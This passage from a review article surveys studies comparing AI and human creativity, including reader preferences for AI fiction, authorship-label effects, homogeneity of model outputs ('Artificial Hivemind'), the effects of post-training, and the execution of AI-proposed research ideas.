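The third figure, −0.86, means that the ideas of people who used AI were much less diverse, but it is based on only six results from four studies. *Generative AI makes creative output more homogeneous* (2026) combines 61 results from 19 studies and finds a much smaller effect, equivalent to a g of about −0.33. A fuller summary of the same review, *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, reports that the effect was stronger in tasks that tightly limited the possible ideas than in open-ended tests of divergent thinking.

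## Writing stories and poems

In the meta-analysis of 28 studies, AI did better than people at finding unusual uses for objects but worse at creative writing. Besides having an idea, a story writer has to choose a point of view, keep the characters believable and decide what to leave unsaid. Researchers have no formula for scoring these choices, so they rely on readers, and the results depend on who the readers are and what they are asked to judge.

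Enjoyment is how much readers like a text. Engagement, which psychologists often measure as "transportation", is how drawn into the story they feel. Literary quality is how well written they think the text is, and originality is how new it seems. Many studies also ask readers to guess whether a person or a machine wrote the text, which is separate from judging its merits because a reader can recognise that a machine wrote a poem and still like it.

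### Imitations of famous poets

The best-known poetry experiment, which Porter and Machery of the University of Pittsburgh published in 2024, used a model that is now obsolete. Creamer explains in *AI Poetry Rated Better Than Poems Written By Humans* that they had GPT-3.5 imitate ten English-language poets, including Chaucer, Shakespeare, Emily Dickinson, T. S. Eliot and Sylvia Plath. They showed the imitations and real poems by the same poets to non-expert readers, who preferred the AI poems and were more likely to think that a person had written an AI poem than a real one.

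The difficulty of the real poems may explain both results. Chaucer's English is about 600 years old, and many readers need several attempts at a poem by Eliot, while an imitation by GPT-3.5 is probably clear on first reading. The experiment shows that even an early chatbot could please casual readers, but not how people who read poetry regularly would have judged the imitations.

### Trained writers and general readers

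Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, compared the judgements of both kinds of reader on the same texts. They recruited 28 writers from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing to imitate 50 award-winning authors, such as Han Karg, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood, in excerpts of up to 450 words. The writers earned $75 per excerpt and had no time limit.

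Three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) received the same instructions as the writers. For each author, the instructions contained 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of what should happen in the excerpt. The researchers then paired each human excerpt with an AI excerpt in the style of the same author.

The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers chose between the two excerpts without knowing the source of either, and the writers never judged their own work. Readers saw only the two excerpts when judging writing quality, but when judging style they also saw the original author's passage and picked the excerpt closer to it.

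The researchers report the results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. When the trained writers judged quality, the ratio was 0.13, which the paper describes as roughly an eightfold preference for the human excerpts. But the ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI excerpt by the odds of choosing the human one. If readers choose the AI excerpt with probability p, then

odds ratio = [p / (1 − p)]²

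so a ratio of 0.13 means that p is about 27%. The trained writers therefore chose the human excerpt nearly three times as often as the AI one, not eight times. The table gives all the results as percentages.

| Share of choices that went to the AI excerpt | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, model with instructions only | 27% | 57% |
| Style, model with instructions only | 29% | 51% |
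| Quality, model with extra training on the author's books | 58% | 70% |
| Style, model with extra training on the author's books | 74% | 80% |

When the AI was given only instructions, trained writers clearly preferred the human excerpts for both quality and style, while general readers preferred the AI excerpts for quality and had no preference on style.

The general readers also barely agreed with one another about quality. Their agreement was 0.08, compared with 0.41 among the trained writers, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. The 57% therefore reflects a slight overall preference for the AI excerpts, not a consensus that they were better.

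### What training on an author's books changes

The lower half of the table shows results from fine-tuned models, which are existing models given further training on a narrower set of texts. Chakrabarty and colleagues bought the complete works of 30 of the authors, all living, as e-books and cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words. GPT-4o described what happened in each passage. The researchers then trained a separate version of GPT-4o for each author to turn such descriptions back into the author's prose. They left out the passages that the human writers had imitated, so that a model could not recall the answer.

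The trained writers now preferred the AI excerpts too, narrowly for quality and by a wide margin for style. The two groups of readers combined preferred the AI excerpts on quality for 28 of the 30 authors, although the lead was statistically reliable for only 21. Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words of raw text cost a median of $81 per author.

Fine-tuning evidently removed habits that trained writers dislike. A program that detects AI writing flagged 97% of the excerpts from models given only instructions, but 3% of those from fine-tuned models. Among the instruction-only excerpts, trained writers were less likely to choose those the program flagged more confidently. Clichés explained only about 16% of this link.

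The table is an imperfect before-and-after comparison because its first half covers 50 authors and three models, while its second half covers 30 authors and only GPT-4o. The fine-tuned models also learned from each author's complete works, whereas the human writers had 20 passages and whatever they had already read. This helps explain the models' very large lead on style. It matters less for quality, since a good excerpt doesn't have to imitate the author closely.

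### Why a default chatbot is a poor test

Post-training encourages a chatbot's usual prose style, but the model can write in others. The novelist Vauhini Vara, whom Chakrabarty and colleagues quote, calls ChatGPT's voice "polite, predictable, inoffensive, upbeat", which suits an assistant but not a narrator. Once GPT-4o, the same underlying model, had learned from an author's books, trained readers preferred its excerpts to those written by people.

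*StoryScope* (2026) reports that, by default, AI stories spell out their themes and moralise more than human stories do, and usually follow a single plot from beginning to end. A human mystery might open at the funeral and work backwards through several decades, while an AI version goes from the first clue to the solution. Models also tend to describe a tight chest, cold sweat and dim light where a human author might write that a character felt afraid.

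Better instructions improve AI writing, though not always enough to match human writing. Asano and Bastos, in *How Creative is AI writing?*, asked 58 people with a background in creative writing to rank endings for 25 Japanese stories. The participants ranked endings written jointly by a person and a model first, human endings second, AI endings from a detailed prompt third, and AI endings from a plain prompt last. Testing only the plain prompt would have made the gap between people and AI look wider than it needed to be.

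The tone requested in a prompt can also affect which qualities a story scores well on. *Evaluation Framework for AI Creativity* (2026) used prompts for stories of about 400 words in different tones, on subjects such as a lone worker in a Japanese convenience store at 3 a.m. Surreal stories scored highest for novelty and melancholic ones for emotional resonance. Clinical stories followed the instructions most closely but scored about 30% lower than melancholic ones for resonance. A claim that a model writes moving or original stories may therefore depend on a single word in the prompt.

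### Whether AI stories are more engaging

In August 2026, Time's *We Want to Love Human Storytelling, But AI Is Simply More Engaging* reported on *Bot or not*, a study by Sears and Weisberg, two researchers at Villanova University. They gave each participant one story and told half the participants that a person had written it and half that ChatGPT had, regardless of the true author. They then asked everyone to rate the story's quality and how absorbing it was.

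The published version of the study had 1,682 participants and used six stories, three written by people and three by ChatGPT on similar themes. According to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026), readers rated the AI stories 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement.

The large number of readers makes this result look more general than it is. The experiment used only three stories on each side, so one dull human story could account for much of the difference, however many people read it. The experiment is good evidence that people preferred these three AI stories to these three human ones, but much weaker evidence about AI stories in general, which are the subject of the headline in Time.

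*I, ChatGPT* (Appel, Malecki and colleagues, 2025) used far more stories and got a different result. The researchers gave 100 German students 50 minutes to write an entertaining story of up to 400 words, each on a different subject, such as a creative saleswoman. GPT-3.5 wrote 100 stories on the same subjects in September 2023. Then 380 people each read one story, chosen at random from the 200.

Readers found the AI and human stories equally novel and entertaining, but the AI stories less engaging. The researchers attribute this to GPT-3.5's use of fewer pronouns like "I" and "she", which help a reader see events through a character's eyes. This is only a correlation, because nobody tested whether adding pronouns made the stories more engaging. The human writers were students taking part for course credit, so the result is weak evidence about professionals.

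The fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence has also tested AI against professionals, though less formally. He and three other authors, including Robin Hobb, each wrote a story, and he mixed these with four by AI. Lawrence (2025) says that the four authors have sold about 15 million books between them. PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories* reports that 964 people voted on the eight stories, each about 350 words long. An AI story came first, and the AI stories had a higher average rating than the human ones.

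Lawrence believes the length of the stories decided the result. He is sure people would win every time with 20,000-word novellas, but he could not persuade enough readers or authors to take part in such a test. He also notes that the people who vote on his site like to read books, and that good stories get harder to write as they get shorter. In 2025, Chakrabarty and colleagues thought models could not yet keep a plot and its themes coherent over thousands of words on their own, but would soon be able to. Blind tests of stories a few hundred words long cannot settle how models compare with people at greater lengths, and current models can handle much longer texts than the models in these experiments could.

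### Guessing the author

Readers in these experiments were generally poor at telling human writing from AI writing. In two further studies, Sears and Weisberg had 905 people read a human story and an AI story and guess the origin of each. The readers did no better than chance. As a group, Lawrence's voters got three stories right and three wrong, and were undecided on the other two.

Other people can distinguish AI writing from human writing well. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2026), 19 annotators were right 87.6% of the time on average across 16 collections of text in nine languages. Familiarity with AI probably explains part of the difference. In the Villanova studies, self-described AI experts guessed better, but self-described fiction experts did not. Knowing good writing does not seem to help much unless the reader also knows how chatbots tend to write.

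Readers' failure to identify the author does not show that AI writes as well as people do, because a dull human story and a dull AI story can be just as hard to tell apart as two excellent ones. The annotators' study separates identification from preference, and it found that people did not always prefer human text, especially when they could not tell where it came from.

### The effect of the label

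Readers give the same text a lower rating if they believe that AI wrote it. Messingschlager and Appel (2022) tested this in two experiments, with 325 and 489 readers, by keeping the text the same and changing only the stated author. Readers felt less drawn into contemporary fiction when they were told that an AI had written it.

Appel and colleagues found that readers were more absorbed in a story when they thought a person had written it, with effect sizes of d = 0.45 and 0.44. (d is Hedges' g without the correction for small samples.) If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average reader who thought the author was human was more absorbed than about 67% of those who thought it was an AI. The label made no difference for science fiction, perhaps because a machine seems a more suitable author for a story about the future.

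*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* covers 16 experiments with 27,491 participants, who consistently rated writing lower when they believed that AI had written it or helped to write it, partly because they saw it as less authentic. Changing a story's style or details did not reliably reduce the drop in ratings, according to PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*.

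Not every experiment finds the effect. In *Know Your Author* (2026), average ratings were 4.72 for stories with a human label, 4.52 with an AI label and 4.37 with no label, but none of the differences was statistically reliable. The gap between the human and AI labels was a d of about 0.14. The study had only about 250 readers in three groups, so it could easily have missed an effect that small.

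Labelling a story as AI-written can also offset some of its advantage in quality. Il Foglio reports that readers in the Villanova study gave ratings about 3% higher when they thought a person had written the story, which is smaller than the 6% and 8% advantages of the AI stories themselves. AI stories with a human label received the highest ratings, according to The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026). A study that labels its texts truthfully therefore combines two opposing effects, the higher quality of the AI stories and readers' preference for the human label.

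Language models are also biased toward writing labelled as human. Meredith Martin and Wouter Haverals asked 556 people and a panel of models which of two texts better captured a given style, and sometimes swapped the authorship labels. Both groups changed their judgements with the label, according to Princeton CDH's *Everyone prefers human writers even AI* (2025). Using a model as the judge therefore removes the bias only if researchers also hide who wrote each text.

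People's ratings of a story labelled as AI-written don't always match their behaviour. For *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) had 654 people read the beginning of a story that GPT-4 had written in the style of the author Jason Brown. Readers who believed that AI had written it rated it lower. But the researchers explain in BahamasB2B's *Who Wrote It Better?* that most readers would give up as much money and time to finish the story whether or not it was labelled as AI-written.

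However, Holloway, in *AI-Generated Stories Outperform Human Writing in Reader Ratings*, mentions a study of more than 14,000 self-published books in which those with signs of AI writing sold less than human ones. The difference may not come from the prose, because the books with signs of AI writing may also have had worse covers, less editing or no existing readership.

### Whether readers' preference is the right standard

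One argument for judging fiction by readers' preferences is that most fiction is meant to be enjoyed. A blind vote measures that enjoyment directly, without the influence of the author's reputation. Il Foglio's article calls it an "aesthetic prejudice" to value a story more because of the life and hard work behind it. The label experiments give this criticism some support, since readers rated the same text differently depending on its label. Experts also cannot easily claim that they would always recognize machine writing, because trained writers chose the excerpts from fine-tuned models when they did not know the source.

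Readers' preferences also matter in law. American courts consider the effect on the market for the original when they decide whether someone may copy a book without permission. Chakrabarty and colleagues, one of whom is a law professor, argue that readers' preference for AI imitations is evidence of harm to that market. A reader who buys the imitation instead of the book costs the author a sale, regardless of what critics think of the imitation.

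The first objection to these results is that the experiments favour prose that is easy to follow, because participants read a few hundred words once, for a small payment. Weisberg herself suggests that AI stories did well because they are clearer and more direct. Cameron Jones, a psychologist quoted in Il Foglio, says that models learn to be a sort of "average, inoffensive and accommodating individual" who can appeal to almost anyone. Many admired books lack such broad appeal, and some would lose a blind vote against a competent thriller.

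The trained writers' greater agreement with one another also supports taking expert judgement seriously, because it suggests that they were responding to something in the text. They may just have learned the same prejudices on similar courses, but a shared dislike of chatbot prose cannot fully explain the agreement. Their agreement about quality rose to 0.67 on the fine-tuned excerpts, where they sometimes chose the human text and sometimes the AI one.

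Some critics reject blind reading altogether. *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025) points to a long tradition in literary studies which holds that the meaning of a work depends partly on who readers think wrote it, and why. A prison camp memoir, for example, means something different if nobody lived through the events it describes. On this view, it is not a mistake to think less of a story after learning that a machine wrote it.

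A dispute in December 2026 concerned this kind of information. *GenAI is like a magnet for poor decision-making* (Camestros Felapton, 2026) describes an issue of *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, on how fiction imagines AI. The editors knowingly included machine-written fiction. The science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* said that this was the journal's own problem, but objected to the made-up biography of the "author", which mentioned *Clarkesworld* and two other magazines.

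Readers' preferences are a reasonable basis for predicting whether people will read AI fiction, and they show that machines can write things people enjoy. But they are a poor measure of originality. A reader who sees one story cannot know whether the model has written a hundred like it, and the experiment in which AI did best rewarded the models and the MFA writers for copying styles that Han Kang and Salman Rushdie had already invented. In Boden's terms, working within an existing style is exploratory creativity at most, and neither the models nor the human writers had to invent a new style in any of these experiments.

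## Producing many different answers

A language model's answers to a request can all be good and still be nearly the same. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, asked a language model several times for a short story beginning "Without a goodbye". The three answers they print are competent openings, but in all of them a woman called Elara has vanished, her side of the bed is cold, and a man called Liam is wondering where she went. One story adds a note on the fridge and another a half-read book.

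*SimpleStrat* gives an even simpler example of low diversity across answers. A model playing rock paper scissors chose rock 99 times out of 100. Rock is as good as any other move in a single game, but an opponent who noticed the pattern would win almost every time.

Repetition matters to a company that wants 50 different product names, or to a school where every pupil asks the same chatbot for an essay idea, but not to someone who wants one birthday poem.

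### The Artificial Hivemind study

The best-known study of this repetition is *Artificial Hivemind*, by Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025). They collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had made to chatbots, chose 100 of them, and had more than 70 models answer each one 50 times. They turned every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They compared the embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical texts and which the Divergent Association Task also uses to compare single words.

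In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82 for the 25 models the paper covers in detail. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two of Alibaba's Qwen models gave exactly the same one: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

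The study's most famous example is the request "Write a metaphor involving time". The researchers reduced the embeddings of 1,250 answers to two dimensions and plotted them. The answers appeared to form two clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

### One river and many smaller ideas

In September 2026, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues challenged that description in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They collected 750 new answers about time from 15 models by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and examined 2,150 of the original study's answers, which Jiang's team shared with them.

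A two-dimensional plot can make groups look simpler than they are. On the new data, the two dimensions captured only 25% to 41% of the variation in the embeddings, depending on the topic and the embedding method. When the researchers searched the full embeddings for clusters, three methods each found more than two, but they disagreed widely on the number. The results are therefore better evidence against there being two clusters than for any other number.

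The researchers also had Claude Fable 5 read each answer and record what it compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the new answers, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. These shares add up to more than 100% because some answers offered several metaphors. In the original study's answers, a river appeared in 90.2% and weaving in 3.3%. Both sets contained one dominant idea and many rare ones, and weaving, the supposed second cluster, was not the second most common idea.

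This correction does not make the models look more inventive. One way to summarise such a distribution is the effective number of ideas,

N = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i)

where p_i is the share of answers that use idea i. Two equally common ideas give N = 2, and the more one idea dominates, the closer N gets to 1. Among the 617 new answers that gave a single metaphor, N was 1.86, which is lower than two equal clusters would give. The river's share of those answers was 85.1%, so if two people each drew one at random, both would get a river about 72% of the time.

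However, Schaeffer and colleagues tested 12 topics, including love, silence and the Internet, and each model's answers were most similar on time. Answers still repeated often across all 12 topics, even though the request had no right answer. On average, the most common idea accounted for 48% of the answers that a language model could classify by idea.

### How similar two different ideas look

The similarity scores are harder to interpret than the metaphors. Jiang and colleagues compared them with the similarity between answers to different requests, which is about 0.11. But any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary, so they will score far higher even if their ideas have nothing in common.

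Schaeffer and colleagues measured the similarity of pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. The median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of the pairs scored above 0.8. A score above 0.8 is therefore weak evidence that two answers express the same idea.

Some of the effect remains under this stricter comparison. Jiang and colleagues found that 61.2% of same-request pairs exceeded 0.8 even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. The current version of their paper is worded more cautiously than the one Schaeffer's team quotes. It calls the two clusters visually prominent regions of the plot and describes the comparison with unrelated requests as only a reference for the scale.

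Newer models have not obviously fixed the problem. The reanalysis covered 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found an average similarity of 0.805 between answers from the same model, in line with the original study. Neither study covers models released in late 2026.

### Whether people repeat each other less

Neither study measured how similar people's answers would be. Many people might well compare time to a river too, since the comparison goes back at least to the Greek philosopher Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to measure the similarity of people's answers in a small pilot, but they suspected that chatbots had written most of the answers they had paid people to write, and did not use them.

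Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, avoided this problem by using an existing collection of chat messages written by volunteers. They took 390 prompts in 13 languages, most with about three human answers each, and had 23 openly available models answer every prompt 50 times. Average similarity, measured with the same kind of embedding as in the other two studies, was 0.657 between answers from different people, 0.750 between answers from different models, and 0.857 between repeated answers from one model.

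Davey and colleagues compare one model's 50 answers with answers from several people because most people hear from many other people but consult the same chatbot. The comparison may seem unfair, since a person who had to answer the same question 50 times would also become repetitive. Comparing different models with different people is more even-handed, and it cuts the gap roughly in half, from 0.200 to 0.093.

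The models' answers were also about four times as long as the human ones. When the researchers cut every answer to its first 500 characters, the gap between one model and a group of people hardly changed. The gap also appeared on a measure of shared letter sequences, which uses no embeddings. The researchers did not run these checks on the comparison between different models.

This is good evidence that models' answers are more alike than people's, but the difference may not lie entirely in the ideas. Chatbots share a style, with similar openings, headings and tone, which could make their answers more alike even when their ideas differ. To separate style from ideas, someone would have to sort the human and machine answers by idea, as Schaeffer's team did with the metaphors.

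More capable models do not seem to give more varied answers. In Davey and colleagues' study, the better a model translated into a language, the less varied its answers in that language tended to be. Basque was the only language in which people's answers were more alike than those of different models, but some of the smallest models produced gibberish in Basque, which lowers similarity without adding ideas. Schapiro and colleagues likewise found that models with higher scores on a general knowledge and reasoning test tended to give less diverse answers to the Artificial Hivemind requests (a correlation of −0.59).

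The same pattern appears on standard creativity tests. *Large language models are homogeneously creative* (Wenger and Kenett, 2026) compared many models with people. Individual models matched or slightly outperformed the average person on most tasks, according to PsyPost, but the models' answers were significantly more alike than people's, especially among models from the same company.

### Why post-training can narrow the answers

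Much of the narrowing happens in post-training, after a model has learned to predict text. In the word lists that Schapiro and colleagues collected, post-training raised the average score but greatly reduced the number of different words the models used.

Zhang and colleagues trace part of this to the people who rate answers during post-training. Psychologists have long known that people tend to like things that are familiar and easy to take in. To see whether raters share this preference, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers with the same correctness score from a public set of ratings. They measured how typical each answer was by the probability that a model without post-training assigned to its words. Raters tended to find the more typical answer in a pair more helpful.

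They then worked out what this preference would do to a model. Suppose the reward for an answer is its true quality plus α times the logarithm of its original probability, so that α measures the raters' taste for typical text. Developers train the model to earn high rewards without moving too far from its original behaviour, and a number β sets how strongly they hold it back. Among answers of equal quality, the result is

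new probability ∝ (original probability)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

For example, suppose a model originally tells three equally funny jokes about coffee with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. If α is 0.6 and β is 0.3, then γ is 3. Cubing the probabilities and rescaling them to add up to 100% gives 78%, 17% and 5%. The arithmetic is the same as for lowering the temperature, but the change applies to whole answers and becomes part of the model. Even a mild preference for familiar answers can have a large effect, because it decides between answers that are otherwise tied.

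Raters' taste cannot be the whole explanation, however. Zhang and colleagues measured the variety of poems from an open model, Tulu 3, at successive stages of training, scoring variety as 100% minus the average similarity. The score was 45.4% before post-training, 20.8% after training on example answers, and 10.8% after training on preferences. About 70% of the fall came before the preference stage. Some of that early loss may be harmless, since a model that has not yet learned to follow instructions can produce varied poems by going off topic.

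The chat format may also contribute. Yun, An and colleagues found in *The Price of Format* that the hidden markers separating the user's messages from the model's make answers more alike, even at a high sampling temperature.

Another possible cause is the reward model, a second model that predicts which answers people will like. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers, and found that reward models' scores matched the human ratings less well among answers that people considered about equally good. If a reward model scores one of several equally good answers higher than the rest, training will favour that answer. Part of the weaker match is a statistical effect, though, because correlations usually shrink when the answers differ less in quality.

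Narrowing is not inevitable. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models give answers that are too varied for the task, and that further training on suitable examples can correct either too little variety or too much.

### Asking for variety

Changing how the model picks words does not help much. Jiang and colleagues tested min-p, a sampling method that adjusts the cut-off for improbable words according to the model's confidence. This allowed them to raise the temperature to 2.0, but most pairs of answers still scored above 0.8 for similarity. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that min-p is a poor test of what users can do without retraining a model, because human ratings collected by min-p's own inventors show no gain in diversity.

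The researchers tried changing the prompt instead. In one version they told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery, and in another they told it to consider what most language models would write and then do something different. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. The share of answers the classifying model could not assign to any idea also roughly doubled. Those answers might be fresh ideas or muddled ones, and the researchers did not measure quality.

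Zhang and colleagues had more success with verbalized sampling, which asks the model to write five answers at once and state the probability of each. With this prompt, the stories beginning "Without a goodbye" included a friend's email about moving to Patagonia, the last star in the universe going out, and a DJ collapsing behind his turntables. In creative writing, the answers were 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from an ordinary request. On Tulu 3, the method kept about two thirds of the diversity the model had before post-training.

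People noticed the difference too. Raters compared pairs of answers on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | One answer per request | Five answers per request | Five answers with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all the improvement came from asking for five at once, presumably because the model could avoid repeating jokes it had already told. The probabilities made more difference for poems and stories. Quality stayed about the same overall, although a language model did the grading. Smaller models lost some quality and gained less diversity than larger ones.

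The stated probabilities may not help on other tasks. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) tested simple questions with many possible answers. Within 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possibilities when the prompt just asked for all of them, but 77.6% with the original verbalized sampling prompt. Another option is to divide the possible answers into groups and draw from each. *SimpleStrat* reports up to five times better coverage with this method.

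Someone who wants variety can also ask several models. In Davey and colleagues' figures, using several models instead of one lowered the average similarity from 0.857 to 0.750, about half the gap to the human figure.

### When many people use the same model

People who take ideas from a model can end up with similar work even if they write every word themselves. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, tested this with short stories. Some writers had no help, some could get one idea from a language model, and some could get up to five. All wrote their own stories, which 600 other people judged, according to The Public's Radio.

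The judges found the stories by writers with access to AI ideas more creative, better written and more enjoyable, and the less creative writers gained most. But those stories were more similar to each other than the stories people wrote without help. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, because each writer does better by using the AI's ideas but readers in general get a narrower range of stories. The experiment is from 2024, but later studies, including those pooled to get the figure of −0.86, also found that people who used AI produced less diverse ideas.

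Writers who want help can also ask another person, but comparisons with people working alone leave out that option. McAuliffe's *Q&A* (2026) describes an experiment at Penn State that compared 68 pairs of people with 72 people who each worked with an AI chatbot. The partners took turns listing unusual uses for objects and writing stories. The researchers randomly assigned participants to a human or AI partner and registered their plans in advance, according to the study's preprint, *Creative or Uncreative Partner*.

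The people working with AI produced slightly more uses per object than the human pairs, about 12 compared with 10. Their ideas also seemed more original at first, but the chatbot's ideas averaged about 13 words and people's about three, and the advantage in originality disappeared after the researchers corrected for this difference. ChatGPT's lead on the Alternative Uses Test similarly disappeared when Domanti and colleagues reduced its answers to their core ideas.

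Pairs of people produced more varied ideas than people working with a chatbot, and the gap grew as they went on. The chatbot's repetitive suggestions explained only part of this gap. When the researchers counted only each person's own ideas, people who had worked with another person still had more varied ideas than those who had worked with the chatbot.

Human pairs also did better in a separate experiment with 202 students in Germany. The students worked with another student, with Google or with ChatGPT on tasks such as finding new uses for a pair of trousers and imagining a world without food, PsyPost reports. The human pairs were more creative than the students who worked with ChatGPT, according to BGR's *Two Humans Are More Creative Than One Human With ChatGPT, Study Shows*.

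The Penn State researchers suggest two explanations. Roger Beaty says people draw on their own experiences, whereas a model learns to be predictable. Clin Lai suggests participants may have been less engaged when their partner was a machine. A chatbot with more varied suggestions would help if Beaty is right, but it would do little if the problem is low engagement.

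## Proposing, carrying out and choosing research ideas

In research, unlike fiction, people can test an idea after judging it, and an experiment that sounded original may fail. Comparisons of people and models therefore depend on whether the judges saw only a proposal or also its results. They also depend on who selected the proposal, since a model that writes thousands of ideas needs some way to find the good ones.

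### Ideas on paper

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) was the first large comparison. The team recruited 104 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. Of these, 49 wrote one idea each and 79 reviewed ideas; 24 did both. Writers had ten days and received $300, plus $1,000 if their idea was rated in the top five. Every idea had to be about prompting, which means finding better ways to word requests to a language model. Such projects need little computing power, so other researchers could test them later.

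The AI ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. For each of seven topics, such as social bias or factual accuracy, the model searched for published papers and then wrote 4,000 short ideas. About 95% of these were near-duplicates, which left roughly 200 per topic. The model then ranked the remaining ideas by comparing them in pairs over five rounds, and reviewers saw the top ones. Si made the final selection for a second set by hand.

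The researchers had a language model rewrite all the ideas in the same style to hide where they came from. In a small check, experts who tried to tell the AI ideas from the human ones were right only half the time. The reviewers scored each idea from 1 to 10 and rated the AI ideas significantly more novel. They seemed to find the AI ideas slightly less feasible, but the study was too small to confirm this.

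The model's ideas were selected from thousands, while each person submitted only one. A researcher with a promising idea also has a reason to keep it rather than give it to a study for $300. The novelty scores were based only on the written ideas, because nobody had carried them out yet.

### The same ideas after 100 hours of work

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 other researchers each try one idea from the first study. They spent an average of 103 hours on it and wrote a short paper about the results. Nineteen of the ideas came from people and 24 from the model. Participants chose their preferred topics but received an idea at random, without knowing whether it came from a person or the model. They could change experimental details, such as the data they used, but not the proposed method. At $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, each project cost about $2,660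 in pay alone, which helps explain why such trials are rare.

A group of 58 reviewers, who did not know the source of the ideas either, then scored the papers and code.

| Average score (1 to 10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
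| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Reviewers could only estimate how effective an idea would be before the work began. Once they had results, the effectiveness score fell by 1.88 points for AI ideas and 0.05 for human ideas. The AI ideas ended up with lower averages than the human ones on all four measures.

The trial gives good evidence that reviewers had overrated the AI ideas on paper, but only weak evidence that the human ideas were better. On effectiveness, the AI ideas started 1.17 points ahead and finished 0.66 behind, so their score fell by 1.83 points more than the human ideas' score did. The trial had only 43 ideas, and their quality varied widely, so chance could easily produce a final difference of 0.66. None of the four final differences is statistically significant. Chance is much less likely to produce a difference of 1.83, and the AI ideas' scores fell significantly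 more than the human ideas' scores on every measure.

In principle, comparing each idea with its own earlier score also helps correct for uneven quality, because an unusually strong idea should score well both times and its strength cancels out. The benefit was probably small here, since Si and colleagues found that the earlier scores mostly correlated only weakly with the later ones. Among the AI ideas, those that excited reviewers most on paper tended to excite them less after the work was done.

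Counting each of the 181 reviews as separate evidence puts the human ideas significantly ahead in the final ranking on everything except novelty. Counting by idea is safer, though, because four or five people reviewed each project. If an experiment failed, all of them saw the same failure, so their low scores are little more evidence about the idea than one low score would be.

Differences between the people who carried out the ideas could also have affected the results. Those with AI ideas spent an average of 94 hours on them, compared with 113 for those with human ideas, although they said they knew their topics slightly better. However, reviewers gave the two groups almost identical scores for following the original idea and for code quality, so careless work on the AI ideas is an unlikely explanation.

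### What reviewers missed on paper

When reviewers had only a proposal, they often assumed that the method would work. One wrote about an AI idea for reducing bias, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper." When reviewers also had results, nearly every review discussed them. An AI idea called "Empathetic Cascading Networks" received a low overall score because it did little better than a basic prompt asking for empathy.

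Once the experiments were finished, reviewers also pointed out faults that were already present in the proposals but had rarely been raised at that stage. They complained that a method had been compared only with the simplest alternatives, that its measures differed from those in other studies, or that it needed too much computing power.

Some AI ideas were also too ambitious for one person to complete in three months. "Sociolinguistic Role-Play Prompting" required native speakers of several languages to rate a model's answers, and a reviewer of the proposal called this a possible major contribution. The researcher who carried out the idea used a language model as the rater instead, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human checks. Researchers dropped the human raters from six of the 24 AI ideas and from none of the human ideas. But when Si and colleagues left out those six, the AI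 ideas' scores still fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores, so overambitious plans explain only a small part of the drop.

The trial tested one model from 2024 on one kind of research, and current models may well propose sounder experiments. But judging an idea from its text is still difficult. In *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026), a judge compared 26 ideas that researchers had carried out with rewritten versions that nobody had tested. The judge saw only the text and preferred the untested version in ten cases. Access to related papers did not prevent this. Some of the rewrites may have been better, but the judge had no results to base its choice on.

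### When the model does the research

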